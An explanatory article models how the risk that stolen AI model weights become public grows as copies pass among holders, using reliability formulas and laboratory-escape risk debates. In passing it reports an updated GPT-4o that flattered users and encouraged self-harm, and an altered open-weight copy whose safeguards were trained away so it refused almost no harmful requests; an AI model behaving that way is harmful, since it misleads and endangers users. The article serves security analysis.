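# How the risk of public release grows as stolen AI model weights pass from holder to holder

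## Stolen weights, their holders and the argument that they will leak

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A frontier model, meaning one close to the best that exists at the time, has enough weights to fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who obtains the file and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge, so governments and AI companies treat the theft of weights as a security problem. A thief can also give copies to others, who can lose or publish them, and the model may end up on the open internet through an organisation that neither the developer nor the original thief ever dealt with.

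### What a thief takes

Training is the expensive part of making a model. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on how developers could protect their weights cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, treats access to the weights as equivalent to having trained the model.

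According to RAND, a thief who has the weights file also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. Computing power is harder to get. A price per thousand tokens applies only once the machines are in place, and the machines for the largest models are expensive. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the need for hardware and expertise concentrates misuse of the largest downloadable models among well-resourced actors.

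A thief steals model weights by copying them. The developer's own file stays in place and keeps working, so no missing file reveals the theft. Police cannot undo the theft by seizing one copy, because they still do not know how many others exist, and the thief needs only storage and bandwidth to make more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a developer can isolate as a single digital object, with the know-how behind them, which is scattered across code, documents and people's memories. Having the weights in a single object helps a developer guard them in one place, but it also lets a thief hand over the whole model at once.

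### Who counts as a holder

A *holder* is an organisation or person that has a usable copy of the weights. In a *transfer*, a holder gives a copy to a chosen recipient. In a *re-theft*, someone steals a copy from a holder that stole or received it. *Public release* happens when a usable copy becomes available for anyone to download, whether through accident, theft or choice.

A copy is "usable" if someone with adequate hardware and skill could run the model from it, even if the holder lacks that hardware. A criminal group with a rack of hard drives and no data centre could make little use of a frontier model, but it could upload the file as easily as a national laboratory.

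Four borderline cases show where the definition draws the line.

Someone who has an encrypted copy of the weights without the key cannot run the model, and is not a holder unless they obtain the key or the encryption fails. But a computer must decrypt the weights to use them, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Priorities*, so encryption alone does not protect them while the model runs. They recommend confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the weights while the chip is using them, so that a developer can run its model on machines it does not own and keep control of the weights. If the shielding works, the owner of those machines is not a holder. Gekker and colleagues warn, however, that current versions cannot withstand a sustained attack by the most capable adversaries.

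Someone with a partial copy is likewise a holder only if the copy runs. A file that lacks half of the model's layers is of little use until the rest arrives. But someone with a compressed copy that still does most of what the original did is a holder. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats heavy compression as an aid to thieves.

A contractor who can only query the model is not a holder, because they do not have the weights. The host can monitor the contractor, limit the number of queries, cut off access or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these among the controls that are lost over each copy of the weights once someone downloads it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places access to a model on a spectrum from internal use to full openness, with the critical boundary at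 the point where the weights become public. For stolen weights, the earlier boundary between querying the model and possessing the file also matters, because only someone who has the file can publish it. A contractor who administers the servers may well have the file, regardless of the contract's terms.

The last case is a model trained to imitate the stolen one. In this method, called distillation, engineers collect a large number of a model's answers and train a second model to reproduce them. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of drawing billions of tokens from American models this way, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies describe query access on a huge scale, which does not make those companies holders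 of the American weights. Publishing a distilled model is not a public release of the original, even if the distilled model was trained on the answers of a stolen copy.

The definition of public release used here excludes imitations, but a good enough imitation could do much of what the original does. The chance of public release therefore understates the chance that a similar capability reaches the public by some route. The definition does cover a stolen model that its holder has modified by further training, because it is still the stolen model.

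### Who the holders might be

Even before any theft, the developer is often not the only holder of a model's weights. Developers sometimes give outside testers, researchers or early customers access to them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that as more people gain access, the risk of a leak can grow and its source becomes harder to identify.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers attackers ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states, and cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated of them. It also reports that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. Any list of who would get the weights after a state stole them must therefore be inferred from who would have a use for the model.

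An intelligence service is the most likely first thief, since it employs the hackers, but it may not have the data centres. To run a frontier model at scale, it might have to turn to a state laboratory or a domestic technology company with the right chips. The hardware requirement, usually seen as reassuring, therefore gives the thief a motive to share the weights. The armed forces would want the model for their own purposes, and contractors might build software around it. More distant potential holders include proxies, which are groups that a state uses or tolerates without employing them, such as criminal hackers whom the authorities leave alone as long as their victims are foreign. There is no documented theft to study, and so no documented case of a contractor or proxy holding stolen weights.

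The state's motive for taking the file would partly determine how many of these organisations received it. Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* goes through the possible motives. A state might take an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research, which would give it good reason to restrict access to its copy. It might remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development, which could involve many agencies. Or it might sell copies to other states, perhaps for $100 million or more, though Banerjee doubts that the market is a good one, because a buyer gets little for the money if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind.

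### The argument in premises

The case for expecting a leak runs as follows.

1. Every holder has some chance, over any given period, of being the source of a public release.
2. The number of holders grows after the first theft.
3. The holders fail separately enough for each new one to add to the total risk.
4. Nobody can undo a public release.
5. So the chance that the weights become public rises well above the chance that the first thief alone would let them out.

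The premises do not justify the words "well above" in the conclusion, because the size of the effect depends on how likely each holder is to leak the weights, and the premises do not give those probabilities. A dozen later holders may add very little risk if they are all far more careful than the first thief, but a single careless one may account for most of the total.

The relevant evidence for the first premise is how often organisations that guarded comparable secrets have lost them. There is a little such evidence for AI itself. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. This is compatible with the absence of documented thefts, since people who received a model legitimately can also leak it. Banerjee objects that a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model, because publication would expose the theft and somewhat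 harm its diplomatic relations. The developer could recognise its own model, for instance by using a secret phrase to which it had trained the model to respond. This is a good reason to expect few deliberate releases by governments, but it does not apply to accidents or re-theft, and it is weaker for a proxy whose actions the state can disown.

The second premise needs evidence about conduct, above all about whether states that steal digital tools keep them or share them. The thief also has more control over this premise than over any other. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights. A careful state could therefore add users without adding holders, by keeping a single copy in one well-guarded data centre and letting every other agency send queries to it.

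Whether holders lose their copies independently depends on how much they share, such as software, suppliers, staff or enemies. If two laboratories run the same vulnerable server program, one attacker could steal both copies, in which case the second laboratory added less risk than a simple sum would suggest. Dependence can also increase the risk. If a leak becomes harder to trace as more people have access, each holder has less reason to fear blame, and some may take less care. The formula for the combined risk of several holders has to assume how dependent they are, and the best check on that assumption is past incidents in which several organisations lost the same secret.

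### Why nobody can undo a public release

The fourth premise is that a developer cannot recall a leaked model. One release by any holder at any time is therefore enough to make the weights permanently public, so the probability to estimate is the chance that at least one release ever happens. If developers could recall leaked models, the quantity to estimate would be how long each leak lasted.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and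 people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month.

Every question to a hosted model goes to the developer's servers, so the developer can update the model for everybody by changing the file there. A downloaded copy sits on the user's own machine and can run without contacting the developer, so the old version keeps working until its owner chooses to install a safety update. People who took a model in order to misuse it will not install one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of a public model or to ensure that they all receive safety updates. Tse and colleagues likewise call open release one-directional. Their framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so this view is not limited to critics of open release.

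Takedowns help somewhat. Websites that host models can delete the files, which the 2026 edition of the safety report describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But determined people will still find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere.

Safeguards inside the model are also fragile, because anyone with the weights can train them away. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) described a publicly available altered copy of an open-weight model. In tests, the copy refused almost no harmful requests, and it had lost no measured capability. Precautions that the developer takes before or during training last longer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may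 also remove some useful abilities. A developer has to do this before the theft, when it may be relying on its control of the servers.

The developer loses much of its control at the first theft, because it cannot update the thief's copy. Until public release, however, only a limited number of holders have the weights. Governments can try to identify, threaten or bargain with these holders, who also have their own reasons to keep a valuable asset scarce. After public release, neither government efforts nor the holders' incentives do much to limit the spread. RAND excludes public models from its study on the ground that securing particular copies no longer has any value.

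A public release can't be undone, but it may matter less the later it happens. The 2026 safety report estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap persists, a model leaked a month after its theft would give strangers something they couldn't otherwise get. If the same model leaked three years after the theft, it would probably be worse than what they could already download.

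## The chance that at least one of several holders is the source of a release

Stolen weights stay private only while every holder keeps its copy private. Engineers call a system that fails as soon as any one part fails a *series system*. NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ships and their equipment, traces the standard formula for such systems to the team behind the German V-1 missile in the Second World War. The formula combines a separate probability for each holder into one probability for the whole group. The arithmetic is simple, but people disagree about which probabilities to use and whether the holders fail independently, as the formula requires.

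### One year and five holders

A holder's *release probability* is the chance that this holder is the source of a public release over a stated period, here one year. Write it as p₁ for the first holder, p₂ for the second and so on. The chance that the first holder keeps its copy private for the year is 1 − p₁. Suppose that the holders are independent, so that news about one of them would not change anyone's estimate for the others. The chance that all n holders keep their copies private is then the product of their separate chances, and the chance P of at least one release is whatever remains:

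P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Mathematicians shorten this to P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where the sign ∏ means that one multiplies the bracket for every holder.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five holders have annual release probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Their chances of keeping the weights private for the year are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. These multiply to 0.664, so the chance of at least one release within the year is 33.6%.

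Adding the five percentages gives 38%, which is too high because the sum counts twice any year in which two holders leak. The error shrinks when every probability is small. Five holders at 1% each add up to 5%, and the formula gives 4.9%.

The series model requires that the parts fail independently and that the first failure bring down the whole system, according to NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook. The second condition fits public release well because nobody can undo a release. Independence is much more doubtful for holders that share software or suppliers.

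### Release rates and holder-years

Annual probabilities are awkward to use when holders come and go, or when the period of interest is not one year. A *release rate* expresses the same risk as a continuous rate per year. For a holder with a steady annual probability p, the rate is −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The two figures are nearly equal at low risk and differ more as the risk rises. A probability of 1% corresponds to a rate of 0.0101, and a probability of 20% corresponds to a rate of 0.223.

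Rates are convenient because they add. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) states that the failure rate of a series system is the sum of its components' rates, however each component's failures are distributed over time. If the total rate Λ stays constant for t years and the holders are independent, then

P = 1 − exp(−Λt)

where exp(−Λt) is the chance that nothing has leaked by then. Auburn University's *INSY 7380 Reference*, a set of engineering course notes, sets the proof as an exercise. It follows from the product formula, since multiplying exponentials amounts to adding their exponents.

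| Holder (invented) | Release probability, one year | Release rate per year | Release probability, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.010 | 3.0% |
| B | 2% | 0.020 | 5.9% |
| C | 5% | 0.051 | 14.3% |
| D | 10% | 0.105 | 27.1% |
| E | 20% | 0.223 | 48.8% |
| All five, if independent | 33.6% | 0.410 | 70.8% |

The group's three-year figure is a little over twice its one-year figure, rather than three times, because some releases in the second and third years would be of weights that are already public.

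The natural unit of exposure is the *holder-year*, one holder keeping a copy for one year. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, recommended the equivalent unit for research on dangerous viruses in comments to a US advisory board, filed with the Foundation for Vaccine Research's *Where Should the Red Lines Be Drawn* (2015). He wrote that two laboratories working for three years present about six times the risk of one laboratory working for one year. Holders of stolen weights differ too much for a count of holder-years to be enough, but one can multiply each holder's rate of release by the time it keeps its copy and add the results. If holder E destroys its copy after the first year, the three-year chance of a release from the group falls from 70.8% to 54.3%.

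A risk of "once every ten years" is an average, so the first release could come before or after ten years have passed. At a steady rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one release within ten years is 63%. The chance is the same for any steady rate over its own average waiting time, such as five years for a rate of 0.2 a year.

### Virus escapes from 42 laboratories

In 2012, Lynn Klotz, a physical biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, used this formula to estimate how soon a potential pandemic virus, such as SARS or some strains of influenza, might escape from a laboratory. He counted 42 laboratories that worked on such viruses. He and the science journalist Edward Sylvester report in HuffPost's *Managing Risks That Endanger Health* that there was an 80% chance of an escape from at least one of them within 12.8 years.

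An annual escape probability of 0.3% per laboratory reproduces that figure. Forty-two laboratories working for 12.8 years make about 538 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.997⁵³⁸, or 0.80. At the same rate, the chance reaches 50% after five and a half years, which agrees with another of Klotz's 2012 estimates, reported in Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*. Each laboratory's own chance of an escape over the 12.8 years would be under 4%, which its director might reasonably have thought low.

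In *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, Klotz (2019) worries that a worker could catch an infection that nobody detects or reports, and carry it out of the building. A holder of stolen weights could lose them just as undramatically, for example through a backup that someone left on a badly configured server.

Klotz told Undark that he now regards the 2012 results as out of date. His later calculations use the same formula with different inputs. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) starts from a US government record of accidents between 2004 and 2010, which lists four undetected or unreported infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. That is 0.2% per laboratory per year, which gives an 18% chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories over ten years. At the paper's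 worst-case rate of 2.4% a year, derived from the first official risk assessment for a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, the chance is 91%.

Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, cite a more recent version of the calculation, by Klotz. It assumes 14 laboratories, each with an annual release probability of 0.003, and gives a 15.8% chance of release in five years. Those inputs actually give 19%. A result of 15.8% corresponds to an annual probability of about 0.0025 per laboratory, so one of the published figures was probably rounded.

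### Objections to the inputs

Klotz's best-known critic is Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose experiments on the transmission of bird flu between ferrets had set off much of the debate. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier accepts the multiplication but objects to the 0.2% figure. He points out that none of the infections in the government record involved a virus, so for work on viruses the record supports only an upper limit, of less than one infection in 70,000 person-years. The record also covers ordinary laboratories, whereas his staff work through airtight gloves attached to sealed cabinets, and in pairs when they handle animals. He assumes that such measures make them at least ten times safer. He then allows for vaccination and antiviral drugs, which he assumes are 65% and 80% effective. The result is less than one infection in ten million person-years,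 or less than one in a million years for a laboratory with ten workers.

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, used the formula to compare the chance of at least one escape from 30 laboratories over ten years under different escape rates. The rate from the accident record gives a 45% chance. A rate ten times lower, his own guess for a laboratory with rigorous safety practices, gives 5.8%, and Fouchier's rate gives 0.03%. The largest result is about 1,500 times the smallest, entirely because of the difference in escape rates.

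Fouchier also disputed the number of laboratories, saying that just over a handful had worked on the airborne spread of bird flu, all with rigorous safeguards. Klotz replied, in the comments accompanying the Foundation for Vaccine Research slides, that he had meant a wider field that included SARS research, and that some laboratories abroad might be lax. Estimates for stolen weights will have the same problem, because an outsider has to decide which organisations to count before knowing how careful any of them is, and the ones that are easiest to overlook may well be the least careful.

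An absence of recorded accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, point out that a record with no events is compatible with any rate from zero up to three divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. The limit uses three because, by the exponential formula, the chance of seeing no events when three are expected is exp(−3), or about 5%. For 2,044 laboratory-years the limit is 0.15% a year, only a little below the 0.2% that Fouchier rejected. They add that laboratories in several countries have had accidental infections, and that accidents are usually under-reported.

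By the same test, a period without a release would prove little about the risk that stolen weights will be released. If ten holders kept their copies private for five years, those 50 holder-years would still be compatible with a release rate of 6% per holder per year.

Multiplying the failure rates of the cabinet, the vaccine and the drugs, as Fouchier does, gives the right answer only if each safeguard works as well as usual when the one before it has failed. Klotz notes that nobody would prescribe antivirals for an infection that nobody had detected, and undetected infections are the ones that leave the building. In a second example, Klotz and Sylvester report that the Department of Homeland Security cut its estimate of the risk from the planned Kansas laboratory over 50 years from about 70% to 0.11%. A committee of the National Research Council called the new figures "overly optimistic"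 and criticized, among other things, their treatment of dependencies. A developer or a spy agency that multiplies the failure rates of its firewall, monitoring and staff vetting could make the same mistake, since an insider with the right password gets past all of them.

Some specialists doubt that anyone can produce a usable absolute figure. According to Undark, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which carried out the US government's 2016 assessment, questioned whether the data allow an accurate estimate. Human error in laboratories is poorly measured, and the United States has no comprehensive system for recording incidents. Klotz disagrees that the data are too thin. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the field, treats deliberate misuse as especially hard to estimate because malevolent people are unpredictable, while past accidents give at least some basis for estimating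 future ones. This distinction matters more for weights, because a holder of stolen weights faces thieves and disloyal employees as well as its own mistakes, and there is no equivalent of the 2,044 laboratory-years to start from.

Laboratory escapes also differ from releases of weights in what happens afterwards. An escaped virus may infect nobody else, and health authorities can act against it. In simulations by Cohen and colleagues, an infected laboratory worker started an outbreak of 50 or more cases 42% of the time if the laboratory did no routine testing, and 20% of the time with weekly tests and prompt isolation. Klotz therefore has to include the probability that an escape leads to a pandemic, whereas the formula for weights covers only the probability of a release.

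### Whether a release is certain eventually

By this kind of reasoning, the probability of a leak comes as close to 100% as one likes if one waits long enough, but Klotz observes that it never reaches 100% in a finite time. People often conclude that release is "certain eventually", and that claim has to be understood in this sense.

The chance of at least one release is 1 − exp(−H), where H is the total release rate added up over the whole period. This chance approaches 100% if and only if H grows without limit. If the total rate never drops below some fixed level above zero, however low, H must grow without limit, so the chance approaches 100%. At a floor of 1% a year, for instance, H is at least 1 after a century and at least 10 after a millennium.

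If the total rate falls fast enough, a release is not certain to happen eventually. Suppose the total rate starts at 10% a year and declines smoothly, halving every year. The accumulated rate never exceeds 0.1 ÷ ln 2, or 0.144, so the chance of a release over all future time is 13.4%.

However, a falling rate does not always prevent eventual release. NIST's *Lognormal* and the handbook pages that follow it describe two standard models of a changing failure rate. In the exponential law, the rate shrinks by a constant proportion in each period, as in the halving example. In the power law, the expected number of failures grows as a power of time, such as its square root. With a square root, the rate keeps falling, but too slowly for the accumulated rate to level off. The table compares both models with a constant rate.

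| Total release rate (invented) | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1 a year | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.3% | Certain |
| Power law: accumulated rate of 0.1 × √years | 9.5% | 27.1% | 50.7% | Certain |
| Starts at 0.1 a year and halves annually | 7.0% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 13.4% |

Under the power law, release is eventually certain, but the chance takes more than 500 years to reach 90%. The wait can also be very long when the rate is constant. In his comments to the advisory board, Klotz rearranges his formula to calculate how long it takes to reach a chosen level of risk. With 30 laboratories and an annual probability of 0.01% each, the chance of an escape reaches 1% after 3.3 years, 50% after 231 years and 99% after 1,535 years.

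It is hard to say which pattern stolen weights would follow. The rate may fall as holders delete a model once they have a better one, or as thieves lose interest in it. But storage is cheap, and people forget about old drives. A holder may also guard an outdated model less carefully, so the rate could rise as the model loses its value. Each new recipient would add its own rate to the total.

The claim that a release is eventually certain is therefore plausible if some copies survive indefinitely under mediocre protection, but it does not follow from the formula alone. It is also of limited use for making decisions, because an early leak is likely to do more harm than a late one. The chance of a release in the first year or two matters more, and for the five invented holders it is 33.6% within one year and 56.0% within two.

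### How far dependence can move the answer

Even if releases by different holders are not independent, P is at least the largest single release probability, because that holder alone causes a release that often. P is at most the sum of all the probabilities, capped at 100%. For the five holders, P is between 20% and 38% in a single year.

The lower limit applies if E leaks the weights in every year that A, B, C or D does, and the upper limit applies if no two holders ever leak in the same year. The 33.6% calculated by assuming independence is much closer to the upper limit. This is typical when the individual probabilities are small, because independent holders then seldom leak in the same year. Wrongly assuming independence in such a case can overestimate the chance of a release by a good deal, but cannot underestimate it by much.

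The gap between the lower and upper limits widens as risk accumulates. Using the figures in the table of holders, the chance of release over three years is between 48.8% and 99.0%, and it is 70.8% if the holders' risks are independent. For ten holders who each have a 10% chance of release in one year, the limits are 10% and 100%, and the chance is 65.1% if the risks are independent.

Holders' risks usually overlap because of an identifiable *common cause*, a single event or flaw that makes several of them fail together, such as a bug in software they all use. Suppose that each of ten holders has a 10% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, and that attackers have a 5% chance of exploiting a flaw all ten share. If they exploit it, all ten copies leak. Otherwise, each holder has a 5.3% chance of leaking the weights independently of the others. The chance of at least one release is then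 44.7%, compared with 65.1% if the holders had the same individual risk but were fully independent. If the shared flaw accounted for all of the risk, the chance of at least one release would be 10%, the same as with a single holder.

The total falls in this example only because each holder's own probability stays fixed at 10%, so a larger shared risk leaves a smaller separate one. The example does not show that shared software makes a group of holders safer. If an analyst had arrived at 10% by looking at each organisation on its own and had missed the shared flaw, the flaw would raise the total. Ten holders at 10% each, plus a separate 5% chance that attackers reach them all, give a total of 66.9%. An analyst therefore needs to know what a per-holder estimate already includes before correcting it for a common cause.

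### Uncertainty that the holders share

Not knowing how hard it is to keep stolen weights secret can have the same effect as a common cause, even among holders with nothing in common. Suppose there are ten holders and two equally likely cases: secrecy is fairly easy and each holder has a release probability of 1% a year, or it is hard and each is at 19%. The best estimate for any single holder is then 10%, and putting 10% into the formula gives a 65.1% chance that at least one of them is the source of a release within a year.

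That answer is too high. The chance of at least one release is 9.6% in the easy case and 87.8% in the hard case, an average of 48.7%. The average is lower because the combined chance cannot exceed 100%. Raising every holder's chance from 10% to 19% adds only 23 points to the combined chance, because many of the extra leaks happen in years when the weights would have leaked anyway. Lowering every holder's chance to 1% subtracts 56 points.

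The correction applies only to uncertainty that the holders share. If each holder independently had even odds of posing a 1% or a 19% risk, the combined chance would again be 65.1%.

The effect is modest in the laboratory dispute. Someone who gave equal credence to the 0.2% from the accident record and to Fouchier's one in a million might average the two and get a 25.9% chance of an escape from 30 laboratories in ten years. Calculating the chance of an escape under each estimate and then averaging the results gives 22.6%. The gap is smaller here because neither estimate gives a chance close to 100%.

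Because the uncertainty is shared, a year without a release is also evidence about how risky all the holders are. If the ten holders of stolen weights get through the first year without a release, the probability of the easy case rises to 88%, and the chance of a release in the second year drops to 18.8%. The estimate drops because the observer has learned that these are probably careful holders, or that guarding the weights is easier than it might have been, and not because any holder has improved its security. The estimated risk can thus fall year after year while the true rate stays constant, which is one reason to be wary of treating a falling estimate as evidence that release will never happen.

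### When one loss endangers the other copies

A loss at one holder may also raise the risk at the rest. This affects P only if the loss is not itself a public release, because after a release, what happens to the other copies makes no difference to P. For example, a criminal group might steal a copy from a contractor and try to sell it, and the attempted sale might reach the news. Outsiders who hadn't known that the weights had left the developer would then know that there were copies to steal, and could guess who else had one.

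ReliaWiki's *RBDs and Analytical System Reliability*, an engineering reference, explains that the simple product no longer works when the failure of one component changes the failure rates of the others. The calculation then requires conditional probabilities, with the risk worked out for each course of events. Suppose that, if the five holders get through the first year without a public release, news of a private theft then doubles every holder's release rate for the next two years. From the start of the first year, the accumulated rate over all three years is 0.41 + 0.82 + 0.82 = 2.05, and the chance of a release is 87.1% instead of 70.8%. If such news has only a 20% chance of breaking, the overall chance of a release is 74.0%.

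The news could also make the holders more careful. If that halved their release rates for the last two years instead, the three-year chance would be 56.0%. Which effect is larger depends on whether the holders can tighten their security faster than new attackers can find them. A state laboratory is better placed to do that than a contractor that has just learned it is a target.

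## Why the weakest holder matters most, and when it does not

The *weakest link* among several holders is the one most likely to release the weights. The total risk of release is always at least as high as that holder's own, because one holder can leak the weights without anyone else's help. People who say that a secret is only as safe as its weakest link may mean just this, but they may also mean that the total risk is about the same as the weakest holder's, which is true only in some groups.

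The weakest holder matters most when it is far worse than the rest. If one holder has a 20% chance of a release in a given year and four others have 0.1% each, the group's chance is 20.3%, so an analyst could ignore the other four. When the holders are alike, no single one matters most. Ten holders at 2% each have a combined chance of 18.3%, about nine times the chance for any one of them, although none of them looks weak. The five invented holders A to E, with probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, lie between these extremes. E contributes 54% of the group's total release rate, but the group's chance of 33.6% is well above E's 20%.

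Over a long enough period the two readings converge, because the weakest holder alone is nearly certain to leak the weights. After ten years, there is an 89.3% chance that E has released them and a 98.3% chance that at least one holder in the whole group has.

Before the V-1 team had the series formula, its members reportedly assumed that the missile would be as reliable as its least reliable part. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994) in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten missiles all blew up on the launching pad or came down too early, even though the team had tried to use good parts. Small risks can add up across many careful holders, just as they can across many good parts. Twenty holders at 2% each have a 33.2% chance of a release within a year, almost the same as the group that includes E.

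### What each remedy is worth

The table shows how different improvements would change the one-year chance of a release by the five invented holders, if they are independent.

| Change | Chance of a release within a year |
|---|---|
| None | 33.6% |
| A becomes perfectly secure | 33.0% |
| D halves its risk, from 10% to 5% | 30.0% |
| A, B and C all become perfectly secure | 28.0% |
| E halves its risk, from 20% to 10% | 25.3% |
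| All five halve their risks | 17.9% |
| E never receives a copy | 17.0% |

Halving E's risk lowers the chance of public release more than eliminating the risk from all three of the safest holders does. Keeping the weights from E altogether lowers it slightly more than halving every holder's risk does.

These differences arise mainly because E has more risk to remove. Cutting either holder's probability by one percentage point has a similar effect, lowering the total by 0.83 points for E and 0.67 for A. In a group of similar holders, securing just one does little. If one of the ten holders at 2% became perfectly secure, the total would fall only from 18.3% to 16.6%. A large reduction would require improving most of the group or shrinking it.

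Halving a high risk is probably also easier than eliminating a low one. A careless holder might halve its risk by moving the file off an internet-facing server, whereas A would have to rule out every remaining error and every disloyal employee. But the weakest holder may be the one that nobody can influence. A developer has no say in how a criminal group protects the stolen model, and the state that supplied the group may not have much either.

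### Attackers who choose their target

The table treats each holder's release probability as a fixed property of that holder. This is reasonable for accidents but less so for theft, because a thief who finds one holder too hard to steal from can try another.

Suppose instead that the five percentages are the chances that an attack on each holder would succeed and lead to a release, and that a single group of attackers can make only one serious attempt a year. If the attackers know who is weakest, they will attack E, and the chance of a release is 20%. The total risk then equals the weakest holder's risk, and improvements at A, B, C or D do not reduce it. If E becomes perfectly secure, the attackers move to D and the chance is 10%, the same as if E had only reduced its own risk to 10%. Attackers who chose at random would succeed only 7.6% of the time, so holders are considerably safer if outsiders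 cannot tell who has a copy or how well they guard it.

Diversion also makes the remedies in the table less effective. If E halves its risk, but the thieves it deters turn to D and raise D's risk from 10% to 18%, the total risk falls to 32.0% instead of 25.3%.

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, use burglary to show that one owner's protection affects the neighbours differently depending on whether thieves can see it. Suppose a burglar picks at random among identical houses. If one owner puts up a sign advertising an alarm, the burglar picks from the remaining houses, and each of them is at greater risk. An alarm that burglars cannot see protects the neighbours as well, because it makes burglary riskier in the whole area. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study which found that car owners who installed LoJack, a hidden tracking device, received less than 10% of its total benefit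 to society. Hidden monitoring of stolen weights could likewise deter thieves from trying any of the holders, but a holder that thinks only of itself would rather look well defended and send thieves elsewhere.

An attacker may also reach one organisation through another. Fireworks AI, an American start-up, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials, and moved to contain the intrusion. At first it found no sign that anyone had reached its customers' models. On 24 October, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), hackers exploited a security incident at an outside cloud supplier to get into Fireworks' development machines. The company has since confirmed that intruders reached incomplete weights of some customers' models. The intruders would count as holders only if those incomplete files ran. Still, Fireworks' risk evidently depended on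 its supplier's security as well as its own, and an analyst who inspected only Fireworks would have underestimated that risk.

Not every attacker looks for the weakest target. Most internet users come to no harm each year, although many of them are easy to attack. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, argues that this is because criminals who attack people in bulk must make a profit on average. A dog's name may occasionally get a criminal into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the accounts are worth. This argument is much less reassuring about frontier weights, because a single copy is valuable enough to justify months of work on one holder, and the thief needs to succeed only once.

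A thief's effort depends on how much the model is worth to it, and a holder's effort depends on what it stands to lose. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models this as a contest in which the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort is less of a burden to the defender, relative to what it has at stake, than to the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the reverse is true, the defender does all it can and the attacker still presses on. A thief gets the same model whichever holder it robs, but a contractor that loses its copy may lose only a contract, so the thief is most likely to have the advantage against a contractor.

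### Who pays to protect a shared secret

Economists would call secrecy a public good among the holders, because all of them benefit from it, including any that do little to maintain it. Public goods encourage free riding, in which people leave the effort to others.

The usual theory assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, and under the best-shot rule the largest does. Varian illustrates all three rules with city walls. The builders' efforts add up if the strength of a single wall depends on their combined work. If the enemy will climb over at the lowest point, only the lowest section matters, and if the city has several walls, only the highest wall matters.

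Free riding is less of a problem under the weakest-link rule because no one can make up for another person's neglect. Hirshleifer found that people fall short of the ideal amount by less under this rule than under the sum rule, and by more under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed the pattern in experiments where people contributed in turn.

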